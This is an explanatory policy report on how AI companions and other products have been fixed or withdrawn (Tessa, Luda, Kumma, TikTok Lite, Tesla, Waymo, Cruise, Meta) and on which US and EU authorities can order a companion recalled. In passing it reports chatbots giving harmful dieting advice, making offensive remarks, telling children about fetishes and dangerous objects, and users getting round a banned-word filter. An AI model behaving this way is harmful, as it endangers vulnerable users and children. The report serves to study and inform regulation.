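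Tessa's designers had been careful. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that could only choose among replies people had written in advance. Over six months, the team reviewed up to 52,129 user comments, looking for exchanges that had gone wrong. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team rewrote such replies and found only minor errors in the last 26,305 comments. The review took no more than 60 hours. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports that a randomized trial also found Tessa effective.

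The evidence that Tessa was safe applied to an earlier version than the one Maxwell used. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot for NEDA, had added a feature that let it generate new answers. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it. A small company that offers an AI companion built on a rented model could also find that its safety evidence applies only to an old version after its supplier's next update.

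NEDA had earlier warnings. In October 2022 it passed on a complaint that Tessa was telling people to avoid "unhealthy" snacks, and Cass says Tessa gave another bad answer in early 2023. Both times, the answer was fixed and the chatbot kept running. NEDA never brought Tessa back, even in its scripted form. It was also closing its telephone helpline, so people who needed help lost both. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, a 2025 trial of another chatbot, notes that eating-disorder chatbots still mostly use scripts, probably in part because of Tessa.

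Yara AI, a therapy chatbot with a few thousand users, closed in November 2025 without any such incident. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that co-founder Joe Braidwood was worried by Adam Raine's death, reports of delusions among chatbot users, and an Illinois law against AI therapy. He decided to close the app after OpenAI estimated that over a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT.

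That estimate counts people in crisis regardless of the cause, so it was not evidence against Yara. Braidwood had a better reason for shutting it down, which was that he thought today's models are bad at detecting small signs that build up over time. Someone who wants help with everyday stress can slide into a crisis without crossing any clear line. His team had built one mode for emotional support and another that steered people toward human help, but did not think this was enough.

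Yara had run out of money in July, and Braidwood was reluctant to pitch to an interested investor while he had these doubts, so he had less to give up by closing it than a company with millions of subscribers would. The closure may not have made users safer, because many of the people Yara hoped to reach were already using ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Braidwood published templates for adding stricter guardrails to those chatbots.

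Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* recounts that Luke Whiting and a friend shut down a small chatbot they had built for entertainment after seeing messages from users who were close to homelessness or thinking of harming themselves, and that a few people chatted with the bot incessantly. The messages didn't prove that the bot had caused any of this.

TikTok withdrew a feature rather than a whole product. In April 2024, it launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain, with a rewards programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The European Commission opened proceedings on April 22, and TikTok suspended the programme almost immediately. TikTok then promised to withdraw it permanently, and the Commission made that promise legally binding on August 5 (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently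 withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

The Commission could act against the TikTok Lite rewards programme without first showing that its points had made anyone addicted. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* reports that very large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of such a feature before launching it, and that TikTok had not done so. The missing assessment was far easier to prove than addiction would have been. TikTok also lost little by withdrawing the programme, since the app itself stayed available. The Commission's wider investigation of TikTok, opened that February, was still running when the rewards case closed.

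### Luda and Kumma

Scatter Lab withdrew, rebuilt and re-released Lee Luda, a Korean companion chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company launched it on December 23, 2020 and suspended it 20 days later, after users shared screenshots of sexual conversations and offensive remarks about women and lesbians. Chief executive Kim Jong-youn told 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the company had based its list of forbidden words on a pilot with about 2,000 people. Then 820,000 people talked to Luda, and some found ways around the list.

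Scatter Lab had also trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of its other apps. The chatbot answered by picking from 100 million messages that real women in their twenties had written. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the country's privacy regulator found that these users had not properly consented, and fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000). As with TikTok Lite, the regulator could establish a violation without measuring the product's psychological effects on users.

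The new Luda appeared on October 27, 2022. It ran on a new model that wrote its own sentences, and Scatter Lab had replaced personal details in the training data with pseudonyms. The company also added software to detect abusive users and a system to penalize them. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56% of Luda's replies in a random sample were safe, above the company's target of 99%.

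People also used the new version much more. In a three-week test, each user's weekly volume of conversation was about 40% higher than with the previous model, and the share of users with more than 300 exchanges on their first day rose by 67%. If each exchange brought one reply, the heaviest users could expect at least this many unsafe replies in a day:

*300 × 0.0044 ≈ 1.3*

Scatter Lab presented the heavier use as progress. Its changes addressed offensive language and privacy, but they also made the companion more absorbing, which critics of AI companions fear most.

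In a later study, *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues had 176 students chat with the relaunched Luda for four weeks. Average loneliness fell from 28.0 to 26.4 on a 20-question scale, and social anxiety also fell slightly. These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary users, but the study had no comparison group and excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts.

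Luda was unavailable for 21 months, which upset some users. One wrote to the company that Luda had wished them a happy birthday when their own parents hadn't. A rebuild on that scale may be right for a company that has broken the law, but for those users it was little different from a permanent withdrawal.

An American consumer group's tests found that Kumma, an AI teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, would discuss sexual fetishes and tell a child where to find dangerous household objects. The results were published on November 13, 2025 in U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *TOYLAND REPORT 2025* (2025). FoloToy suspended sales. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o was the bear's default model, cut off the company's access for breaking its rules, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). The bear was back on sale after a week.

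FoloToy said it had spent the week reviewing, testing and strengthening its safety software (Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*). Around the same time, Futurism found that customers could again choose OpenAI's models for the bear, now the newer GPT-5.1 versions. When PIRG retested Kumma the next month, the worst answers had gone, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Both the model and FoloToy's own software had changed, so the retest can't show which change made the difference. A week is long enough to block known bad answers, but not to learn how months of talking to the bear would affect a child.

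OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access within days, probably faster than a regulator could have. But it never disclosed the terms, so outsiders don't know what FoloToy had to prove to regain access. A toymaker that loses one AI supplier can also look for another, perhaps one with looser rules.

### Repairs to cars already on the road

Makers of driving software have repaired products remotely while people kept using them, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million American cars because Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises, did too little to keep drivers paying attention. The repair was a software update, quick to install, that added more prominent warnings and extra checks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had opened its investigation more than two years earlier, in August 2021, after a series of crashes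 into parked emergency vehicles.

In April 2024 the agency began a second investigation, into whether the update worked. It had learned of 20 crashes involving updated cars, though that number alone doesn't show that the update failed. The agency was also concerned that part of the update was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it. Drivers who dislike being told to watch the road are the most likely to reverse it, just as dependent users are the most likely to lift a time limit on an AI companion.

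In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's driverless cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software, and in December it filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars.

Cameras on Austin's school buses let the district check the repair independently. Waymo's software updates may have made violations less common, but they did not end them. Five of the 19 violations came in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, and the total had passed 20 by late January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

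The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road near schools when children were getting on and off buses, until it could show that the problem was solved. Waymo declined. This was probably a mistake, because Waymo would have lost only a few hours of service a day in a few places, and the danger was to children. Waymo could reasonably refuse to stop altogether, because its published data showed far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have, whereas AI companion companies have no comparable figures.

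On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after a single crash. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Waymo, another robotaxi company, kept its permits.

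The department said Cruise had at first shown it only the part of the video before the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise planned to deceive regulators in those meetings, but they blamed an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

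Cruise updated the software of all 950 of its cars in November 2023, but by then it also had to regain regulators' trust. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited cost and competition, so the loss of the permits was probably only part of the cause. A regulator that has to rely on a company's own data can't safely let the company keep operating once it has hidden the worst part of an accident. The same would apply to an AI companion company that withheld its worst conversations from investigators.

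### Instagram and Facebook

By 2019, Meta had internal evidence that Instagram might be harming teenagers. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal published an internal slide from 2019 stating that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covered only girls who already had such problems and was based on their own view of the cause. Meta replied that for 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

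A second internal study, which Meta called Project Mercury, came closer to an experiment. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Court filings made public in November 2025 allege that Meta then ended the research instead of publishing it. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. People in such studies know they have stopped using the product, so their answers may partly reflect what they expect to feel. But Meta had the users and the money to run a better trial, as Merck did after VIGOR.

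Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023. In September 2024, before the case came to trial, Meta introduced accounts for teenagers that muted notifications overnight and suggested leaving the app after an hour, though teenagers could ignore the suggestion.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. On August 6, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change how young people can use its platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On August 26, about a week into the states' federal trial, Meta settled with nearly all the states. It did not admit wrongdoing, News From The States reported.

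Under the settlement, Meta must give users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which they can't turn off
- a block from midnight to 6 a.m., on by default
- muted notifications during school hours
- hidden "like" counts by default.

Meta must also do more to keep out children under 13 and to place teenagers in accounts suited to their age (AP, *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, 2026; Meta, 2026). It has six months to make the changes, according to PPC Land (2026). Techlicious reports that most of the terms last ten years, with independent audits for the first five.

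The payments are small relative to Meta's revenue. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the total at $17 billion, while Reuters' *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion. Spread over ten years, either total works out to annual payments of a little over 1% of the $164.5 billion in revenue that Meta reported for 2024. The daily time limit for teenagers may worry the company more, because it restricts how long Meta can show them advertisements.

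Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits and said the protections would only be truly effective if they did. Meta had resisted such limits, but here it made the same argument about competition as Bernstein. A teenager whom Instagram locks out after two hours can open TikTok instead. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the deal does not change Meta's data practices, and notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

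Nobody knows yet whether the limits will help, since Meta's six months don't end until February 2027. Meta could find out by introducing the limits in stages and letting outside researchers compare sleep, mood and use of rival apps between teenagers who have the limits and those who don't yet.

### What made companies act quickly

| Product | From first warning to main action | Was the fault easy to see? | Revenue at risk | Who could force a change |
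|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Seven months from the first complaint, under a day from the last | Yes | None; the service was free | Nobody, though publicity hurt |
| TikTok Lite rewards | Within weeks of launch | Yes, a missing risk assessment | Small | European Commission |
| Luda | Under three weeks | Yes | Small; a new product | Privacy regulator |
| Kumma | Days | Yes | The maker's sales for a week | OpenAI |
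| Autopilot | Over two years | Disputed | Small; the cars stayed on the road | Road-safety regulator |
| Waymo and school buses | About three months | Yes, on camera | Small | Road-safety regulator |
| Instagram and Facebook | About seven years | Disputed | Large | Nobody, until courts became involved |

Seven well-known cases aren't enough to separate these influences properly, especially since the companies with the least revenue at risk also tended to have the most obvious faults. Yara is left out because it had no incident to count from.

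Tesla is the most useful case for telling the influences apart. The repair took more than two years, even though a regulator could order a recall and the update cost Tesla little. Tesla could argue that drivers were at fault for ignoring its instructions, so the agency had to examine hundreds of crashes. Companies that run AI companions can similarly blame their users, as OpenAI has in the Raine case.

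An obvious fault can also lead a company to fix too little. NEDA and Cass dealt with Tessa's first bad answers one at a time, and NEDA questioned the chatbot itself only after a public scandal. Meta had the opposite problem. No single post or feature explained the harm, so it was easy to keep debating the research.

The availability of a substitute seems to have had little effect on how fast these organizations acted. NEDA removed Tessa while closing its helpline, and Scatter Lab suspended Luda although some users felt they had no other friend. Drug regulators consider what patients will do without a medicine, but nobody was responsible for considering what users would do without Tessa or Luda. A substitute affects what happens to users afterwards, so an organization should look for one even when it has to act the same day.

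A large companion service would probably behave more like Instagram than like Tessa, because it has a lot of revenue to lose and the harm that critics fear most is slow and hard to trace. Character.AI restricted minors only after families had sued and California had passed a law. The TikTok Lite case suggests shortening the delay by requiring companies to test features for dependence before launch and hand over the results. A regulator could then act on a missing or failed test within weeks, while researchers were still debating the harm.

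Suppliers could impose the same condition on companion apps that use their models. OpenAI took only days to cut off FoloToy, but suppliers can't put this pressure on the largest deployers, which supply their own models, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT.

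## Who can order a companion changed or withdrawn

Normally only a regulator or a court could force OpenAI to change or withdraw ChatGPT, because no supplier can cut it off. Most authorities with that power have to prove that a company misled its users, mishandled their data or broke a rule about children, and few could act just because a companion did more harm than good.

### The Federal Trade Commission

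The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices in most industries. To prove deception, it must show that a company was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. As in the states' deception cases, the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, and the company may be able to comply by changing its advertising.

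The FTC's power over unfair practices can extend to the product's design. The agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. This test resembles the weighing of crises against comfort in the worked decision. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC needn't wait for a death. But under a policy it adopted in 1980, emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily count as substantial injury, so the agency would find it much easier to act over suicides than over loneliness.

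The FTC usually asks for an order to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation. It has sometimes also made companies delete their models. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with its users' photos, and in 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data the company had collected illegally from children. The FTC could also make a companion company delete a model it had trained on children's chats without their parents' consent, whether or not the model had harmed anyone.

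The drugstore chain Rite Aid is a closer precedent. In 2023 it accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition to watch shoppers, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and that the company had done too little to prevent this. All three companies settled, so the cases don't show what a court would have ordered.

In September 2025 the FTC required Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the maker of Character.AI to explain how they test and monitor companions for harm to children, and how they make money from engagement. It did not include Replika or Nomi. The agency used its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, so the inquiry can't itself end in an order against anyone.

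The findings of the FTC's chatbot study could still matter. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that lawmakers needed empirical evidence to settle debates that revolve around anecdotes and high-profile incidents (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The report had not yet come out in June 2026.

The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 are a more direct threat because they concern possible violations of consumer-protection law. They request documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation appears to be about AI safety in general, so it may never cover the questions that matter most for companions.

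### Medical devices and consumer products

The Food and Drug Administration has the kind of power that critics of companions want, but only over products intended for medical use. It judges this largely from the maker's advertising and other statements. If a company said its chatbot treats depression, the agency could require evidence before sale. It could also order a recall if there were a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

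The limit to medical use gives companies less reason to run trials of their companions. A company that found in a trial that its companion relieved depression couldn't advertise the result without becoming a medical-device maker.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to stop selling a hazardous product and to repair it, replace it or refund its customers. If the company resists, the commission's staff must prove the hazard at a hearing. The commission's powers cover any "article" sold to consumers, including a talking teddy bear like Kumma. It is much more doubtful that they cover an app with no physical part.

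### California

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, bars companies from letting a companion engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Operating a companion without a protocol is illegal, with no need to show that the companion hurt anyone. But the company can fix the violation by adopting a protocol and publishing its details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and at least $1,000 per violation. They have to show that the violation caused the injury, which is as difficult as in an ordinary lawsuit.

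In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported it. Under the text passed by the California Legislature (2026), starting in July 2027, a company that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed companion. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce any risks it finds.

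This is the closest thing in American law to the pre-market approval that Bernstein wants, but the company makes the assessment itself, and no regulator has to accept the result before launch. An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor, but legislators removed that duty.

A bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have put far more of the burden on companies by barring them from offering children any companion foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025). All current language models can occasionally produce a terrible reply, so a strict reading of the bill could have excluded them all.

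Much of Adam's Law consists of specific design rules for users under 18. By default:

- a single session can last no more than an hour, and total use no more than two hours a day
- push notifications are off
- the companion doesn't carry personal information from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.

Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to keep a companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, praising the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

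When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets the company either notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reports the parental alert as mandatory. The choice is sensible for children who aren't safe at home, although it also lets a company avoid building alerts that work.

The attorney general and certain other public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company knowingly left the time limits off for 10,000 children, the maximum would be:

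*10,000 × $15,000 = $150 million*

A penalty of that size could end a small company's product even if no one orders it withdrawn. The attorney general is the only public prosecutor who can seek an injunction, but a child harmed by certain violations, or the child's parent, can also seek one.

The independent audits are of limited use because they start late and initially exempt most companies that specialize in companions. The first audit is due by January 2029 for companions already on the market, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI would have been exempt by a wide margin. For the first three years, the audits will mainly cover large companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

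### New York

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) bars anyone from providing a companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* (New York State Legislature) lets the attorney general sue on "evidence satisfactory to them" and seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. That low threshold applies only to bringing the case, and a judge still has to find a violation. A full year of maximum penalties would total about $5.5 million, a very small sum for a company the size of OpenAI.

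A second law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), was signed on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on January 1. It bars companies from offering minors twelve features, including flattery, personal opinions, and any suggestion that the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user. The law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps.

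The attorney general has to prove only that a company offered one of these features unlawfully, not that the feature made anyone lonelier or ill. This is a big advantage for slow harms that researchers may take a decade to measure. But a feature on the list stays illegal for children even if good evidence later shows that it helps them.

At least one of the twelve could make children less safe. A chatbot must not use information about a minor's mental health that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. If a 15-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot apparently can't take them into account on Tuesday, even to respond more carefully. California's limits on memory avoid this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can write rules under the new law and should deal with this early, if the law's wording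 allows.

The law will also affect adults, because a company must use an approved method to establish that a user isn't a minor before offering any of the twelve features. Adults in New York who want a companion that remembers their troubles, for example, will have to pass an age check. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification.

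*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the penalties could include shutting down a chatbot. The law doesn't mention shutdowns, but it allows injunctions and any other relief a court considers proper. A judge would more likely order the company to remove a feature or check users' ages, since either would end the violation. The attorney general can also seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. It isn't clear whether each flattering message would count as a separate violation.

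Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell what counts as ordinary responsiveness. A tutor that tells a child "great work" could be encouraging the child or flattering them. Companies may respond by making chatbots for minors very bland, and some parents would welcome that.

### Congress and the states

The GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using companions nationwide, is still only a bill. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House approved a different set of child-safety measures in June. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some of them about chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Several senators called the House package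 "toothless." The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

States can also use their older consumer-protection laws. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. The court has not granted the request, but if it did, the state would have used a general law against unfair business practices to withdraw a major product from all minors in Florida.

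Federal policy may discourage some of these efforts. In July, the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies could be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with certain state laws (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). A company that removes flattery for teenagers and says so publicly seems unlikely to deceive anyone, but a cautious company might still use the warning as a reason to do less.

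### Italy's action against Replika

Italy's data-protection regulator has come closest to ordering a companion withdrawn. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to immediately stop processing Italian users' personal data. The order amounted to a ban, because a companion can't hold a conversation without processing what its user writes.

Italy's data protection regulator acted against Replika on the basis of press reports and its own tests, which showed replies unsuitable for children and no working age check. It didn't need a study of Replika's effects on mental health. Luka, the company that makes Replika, already carried much of the burden of proof, because European data law requires companies to be able to show that they comply.

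In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million for inadequate age verification, an insufficient legal basis for using people's emotional data, and a lack of transparency (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). The fine was mostly a punishment, since it came more than two years after the order and the ban had already dealt with the danger.

Data law can stop a product quickly, but it is poorly suited to dealing with psychological harm, because a companion could satisfy every rule on consent and age checks and still make its adult users miserable. The regulator also had no duty to plan for users who would lose their companion. Its order covered only Italy, but Luka changed the companion for users everywhere.

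### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules that a companion regulator would need, on monitoring products after launch and reporting serious incidents. They apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and companionship isn't on the high-risk list. A companion that inferred its user's emotions from their voice could qualify, because the list includes emotion recognition from biometric data, but one that only read text would not. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, and the EU has moved to postpone most of them until December 2027.

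Other parts of the act cover companions. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Since February 2025, the act has also banned systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age or disability, in ways that distort behavior and are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that made children feel guilty for logging off might break this rule. An authority would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm, which would require much better evidence than a few screenshots. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue.

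National authorities can investigate an AI system if they have good reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If they find that it also breaks the act, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. This procedure doesn't let them order any of these steps for an ordinary companion that is dangerous but complies with the act.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can ask such a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. In principle, the Commission could use this power on the model behind ChatGPT. But it would be acting against EU-wide risks, and would probably find that easier to justify for a cyberattack than for emotional dependence.

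### European product safety and liability

The EU's general product-safety rules, in force since December 2024, let authorities order the recall of dangerous consumer goods. The rules state that connected products can endanger mental health, particularly children's. But they define a product as an "item" without mentioning software, so a company could argue that they don't cover companion apps. If the company lost that argument, an authority could order a recall by proving only that the app was dangerous.

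A new liability directive is clearer, because it treats software as a product and covers medically recognized psychological harm. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Judges can also presume causation when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules would help a family that has a disturbing chat log but no access to the company's internal records. The remedy is compensation, so the companion could stay on sale.

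### App stores, payment firms and model suppliers

Private companies can cut off a companion faster than any of these authorities can, and with very little evidence. Their contracts usually let them end service for a breach of their rules, with no hearing and often no public explanation.

Removal from an app store mainly blocks new users. People who have already installed the app can generally keep it, and others may reach the companion through its website. The effect is close to what Public Citizen recommends for a phase-out, though the store probably wouldn't intend that. A payment company can stop subscriptions, which badly hurts a small app that depends on them but leaves a free or advertising-funded one running.

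A model supplier can withdraw a companion more abruptly than anyone else. If it cuts off a companion app, every user can lose their companion the same day, without the notice or practical help that a planned closure could provide. A supplier may also change thousands of companions for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, any app that still runs on GPT-4o will need another model when OpenAI shuts down the last versions in January 2027.

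These companies mostly protect their own reputations and income. They tend to act on sexual content or scandals, which are easy to see, and have little reason to investigate whether users are slowly losing touch with their friends.

### Whether anyone has a general recall power

| Who | What can trigger action | What they must prove | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Complaints, documents or tests | Deception, or likely injury that benefits don't outweigh | Change; occasionally deletion of a model |
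| Food and Drug Administration | Medical claims or reports of harm | Medical purpose; for a recall, probable serious harm | Change or removal |
| California's attorney general | Complaints, or a missing protocol or safeguard | A breach of the law | Fine or change |
| New York's attorney general | Complaints, or a missing protocol or banned feature | A breach of the law | Fine or change |
| European data regulators | Press reports or their own tests | Little at first; the company must show that it complies | Fine, change or a ban on using data |
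| Authorities under the AI Act | Good reason to suspect danger | For most companions, a breach of the act | Fine, change or removal |
| App stores, payment firms and suppliers | Almost anything | Nothing in public | Removal from their service |

Bernstein is right that no US agency can recall companions in general. The Food and Drug Administration could recall a chatbot sold as a treatment, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission could recall a toy. An ordinary companion app is neither, so neither agency could recall it. A court could still order the app changed or stopped, but only after somebody proved a violation.

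The claim is less accurate for Europe, where regulators can already remove a companion that breaks data law or the AI Act. But suppose a companion followed every rule on data, age checks, disclosure and manipulation, and a good trial found that it doubled the rate of suicidal crises. It isn't clear that any European authority could order a recall on that result alone, unless the general product-safety rules cover software.

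### What a workable recall power would need

A law creating this power should define companions by how people use them. If the definition depended on how companies described their products, they would describe them differently to avoid the law, as some now do to avoid medical regulation.

The regulator would also need two standards of evidence. If it seriously suspected harm, it could order a temporary measure, such as a halt to new sign-ups or a limit on long conversations, which would expire after perhaps three months. To withdraw a companion permanently, it would have to show that the harm probably outweighs the benefit and that no available fix would be enough. If the company withheld the data needed to decide this, the regulator could presume that the data would count against the company, much as European judges will be able to do in liability cases.

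The regulator would need access to data before a crisis. Adam's Law requires companies to keep, for at least three years, records of children's conversations that show serious self-harm or a risk of it. By 2028, California's attorney general must set up a public channel for complaints about companions, and New York's new law also requires a website for complaints. If the states pooled these reports, researchers could run the kind of screening that drug regulators use. They would still need hospital records to find out whether a suspicion raised by the screening was right.

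A permanent order should include a plan for existing users that gives them notice where doing so is safe, copies of their chats, and staffed crisis support. It should also bind whoever buys the product, or a company could escape it through a sale like Character.AI's. App stores and model suppliers should have to carry out the order too, since a regulator in one country may have no other way to enforce it against a company in another.

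A government that can switch off a chatbot used by millions could do so because it dislikes the answers, and claim to be protecting public health. The regulator should therefore have to publish its evidence when it acts, and the company and its users should be able to challenge even a temporary order in court within days.
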